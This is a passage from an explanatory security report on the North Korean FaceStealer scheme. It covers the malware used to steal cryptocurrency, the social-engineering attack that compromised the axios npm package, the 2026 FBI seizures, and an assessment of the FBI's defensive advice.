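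DEEPBREATH targeted passwords in Apple's Keychain, data from three web browsers, Telegram data and Apple Notes. The notes could be especially valuable if the owner had saved a seed phrase there. The hackers needed no software flaw to get into the Mac, but they then had to get around one of Apple's protections. A program normally needs the owner's permission to read certain folders, and DEEPBREATH bypassed this by altering the Mac's record of permissions. Apple's antivirus recorded some of the suspicious behaviour, but that type of detection doesn't stop a program from running.

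CHROMEPUSH was disguised as a browser extension for editing Google Docs offline. It could record keystrokes, capture typed usernames and passwords, and copy cookies. Websites use cookies to remember that someone has logged in, so a thief with a copy can sometimes get into an account without the password or a one-time code.

Inman and Hernandez conclude that the hackers wanted as much data as possible, both to steal cryptocurrency and to use the victim's identity and data in later deceptions. This would explain why they collected Telegram data as well as passwords. The researchers don't say whether the victim lost any cryptocurrency.

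They also don't connect any of the seven families to Gemini. They say UNC1069 uses Gemini to "develop tooling", but cite Google's earlier report, which describes only an attempt to write theft code. HYPERCALL shares several design features with the older SUGARLOADER, which suggests that the developers were at least partly reworking their own ideas. That might help explain how the group could have written six new families without AI.

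### How one victim leads to others

The FBI says that after infecting a computer, the hackers search it for wallets, seed phrases and other useful means of access. They also lock the victim out of Telegram or a similar account and use it to approach the victim's contacts.

The FBI writes that the pool of targets and victims "grows exponentially" in this way. This is probably an overstatement, because people in one industry share many contacts and some targets will refuse the repair. Still, the chain is long enough that FBI officials can't determine who the first victim was, even after interviewing many victims (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*).

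The theft may come much later. In several cases the hackers waited between a few months and more than a year for wallet balances to grow before emptying the wallets. A copied seed phrase keeps working even if the owner removes the malware or buys a new computer. Many cryptocurrencies also make balances public, so a thief who knows a wallet's address can monitor its balance without accessing the victim's computer again.

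This delay makes the scheme harder to recognise. Someone who loses nothing in the week after a strange call may decide it was harmless and not think of it when the money disappears a year later. In some of these cases the hackers also waited to take over the victim's accounts, so friends had no early warning either.

### The axios compromise

A victim's access to other people's computers can be worth more to hackers than the victim's own cryptocurrency. Axios is a free package of JavaScript code that developers use to exchange data with web servers. On 31 March 2026, hackers used its lead maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Each version automatically installed an extra package, which put a backdoor on Windows, Mac or Linux computers.

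Google attributed the attack to UNC1069 the same day. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, identified the backdoor as an updated version of WAVESHAPER, the first program on the Mac that Mandiant examined. They also found that someone had connected to the attackers' server through a virtual private network (VPN) node that UNC1069 had used before. This is fairly weak evidence by itself, because other customers may use the same node. The malware is better evidence, because the two versions share unusual details and Google had already attributed the original to UNC1069.

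The Hacker News (2026) names the maintainer as Jason Saayman. His account of how the hackers got in, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, begins about two weeks before the malicious release. Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding. It had channels for sharing LinkedIn posts, along with what he presumes were fake profiles of the company's staff and other open-source maintainers.

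The hackers then scheduled a Microsoft Teams meeting with Saayman, where he saw what seemed to be a group of people. He got a message that something on his system was out of date. He installed the missing item because he assumed it had to do with Teams, and it gave the hackers remote access to his computer. Saayman writes that they had "cloned" the founder's likeness, but this could mean they copied a profile photo, so it isn't good evidence of a deepfake. He also recognised his experience in Mandiant's report on UNC1069, which Google had published about five weeks before the hackers approached him.

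Outsiders noticed the malicious code within about 40 minutes. When users reported it on the project's page, the attacker used the stolen account to delete their reports. Another member of the project contacted npm, and the malicious versions were gone about three hours after the first one appeared.

Larsen and colleagues put the two packages' usual weekly downloads at over 100 million and 83 million. At a steady rate, the more popular one would have had nearly two million downloads in those three hours. But that figure is a poor guide to how many computers the hackers infected, because a project set to use an older version wouldn't have received the malicious one.

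The FBI's November alert describes the hackers luring the maintainer of a "significant open-source JavaScript library" into a fake Teams call, but doesn't name the library. *US seizes North Korean hacking infrastructure, $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency* (Otto, 2026) links the description to axios. An FBI official wouldn't give Greig more details but said the news media had covered the incident widely. The library is very likely axios, because the fake Teams group and the malicious extra package appear in both accounts. The FBI writes that the hackers "nearly" turned one victim into potentially millions. The hackers did publish the malicious versions, but other people caught those versions before they could spread for long.

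According to Zorz, the FBI has seen other attempts against npm maintainers and, more recently, maintainers of packages for the Rust programming language. Tampering with trusted software was previously more typical of UNC4899. Larsen and colleagues warn that passwords and keys stolen through such attacks could lead to cryptocurrency theft, which is UNC1069's usual aim.

### Losses and the November 2026 seizures

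The FBI's total of more than $400 million in 18 months covers the whole FaceStealer scheme, including thefts in which every face on the call was a genuine recording, so it doesn't measure how much the hackers gained from deepfakes, Gemini or any other use of AI. Because of the delays between infection and theft, some of the money may have come from computers infected before that period, and some recent victims may not have lost anything yet.

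On 12 November 2026, the Justice Department announced that it had seized cloud infrastructure that, according to Otto, held the hackers' library of webcam videos. The FBI said Arctic Wolf, JUMPSEC and Microsoft helped with the investigation, so its findings may not be fully independent of those firms' reports.

Seizing the servers probably disrupted the scheme, but the hackers can rent others and register new lookalike addresses. They may also have copies of the videos elsewhere. Stolen seed phrases still work, so earlier victims remain at risk until they move their money.

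The department also announced that day that it had seized or restrained more than $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency, but that money came from the separate Binance theft. An FBI agent told Greig it was unclear whether the hackers had used FaceStealer against Binance. The groups may also share a history. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that North Korea had split APT38 into several arms. One of them is TraderTraitor, which the FBI blames for the Binance theft. These possible links don't justify adding the Binance money to FaceStealer's total.

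### How well the FBI's advice fits the scheme

The FBI expects its recommendations to help against both stolen video and deepfakes. This seems right, because none of the recommendations requires the target to judge whether a face is real.

The most important precaution is to refuse the repair. Zorz reports advice not to run scripts or paste code to fix a meeting app. This works no matter who appears on the call or sends the message, because the hackers need the target to take that step. But people should apply the advice to anything they're asked to install, since Saayman thought he was adding a missing part of Teams. *FaceStealer Scam* (Stone, 2026) includes the FBI's advice to update the app separately, which is a safe way to deal with a fault that might be real.

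The FBI also recommends joining through the official Zoom or Teams app with an invite code instead of clicking a link. The official app won't open the hackers' imitation page, even if the invitation came from a friend's genuine account. Hackers could get around this by hosting a real Zoom meeting and playing their videos there. They would lose the fake error message and the hidden check for wallets, but could still use the chat to ask the victim to run the fake repair.

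Keeping the camera off until you can see, hear and talk with the person who invited you denies the hackers footage for their next deception. It also helps you detect a silent recording, which can't hold a conversation. A deepfake that could talk live might pass this test, although the participants that Arctic Wolf and JUMPSEC studied were prepared videos. If a sound problem prevents the conversation, that's a good reason to leave.

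The hackers control the fake page, including its camera button, so a target who has already given the page access to the camera can't rely on that button to turn it off. Refusing permission in the browser or covering the lens is safer.

The FBI recommends confirming the meeting through a second channel in case the contact's account has been hijacked. If it has, a reply in the same Telegram chat only reaches the hackers. They may also control the person's accounts on other apps, so calling a number the target already had is a stronger check. When the contact is a stranger, like the founder who approached Saayman, the target would need to find the company's contact details independently. The Slack workspace could not verify the founder's identity because the hackers had built it.

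Other common checks are less reliable than phoning the contact. Checking the sender's profile or looking for flaws in a face fails when both are genuine. Examining the link can help, but David (2026) notes in *Don't Trust a Familiar Face in a Video Call Scam* that the link often arrives too late to check early. A target can phone the contact days earlier, when the invitation arrives.

The FBI recommends keeping only small amounts in browser wallets and not storing recovery phrases or private keys on any device. This is meant to limit the damage if everything else fails, but it doesn't protect an employer's network or a maintainer's npm account.

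Anyone who has run the fake repair should create a new wallet on a device the hackers haven't reached and move their cryptocurrency there. Changing the old wallet's password isn't enough if the thief has the seed phrase. In *The 6 stages of FaceStealer*, Matthews (2026) says victims should also change their other passwords and warn their contacts. They should do this from a clean device, since malware that records typing would capture the new passwords. Stone also recommends logging out of all sessions, which can make stolen cookies useless.

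Developers who installed the malicious axios versions never joined a fake meeting, so the advice about calls couldn't have protected them. Larsen and colleagues advised projects to keep axios at a known safe version instead of automatically installing the newest one. They told anyone who found the malicious package to assume that hackers had compromised the computer, restore it to a clean state and replace every password and key on it.
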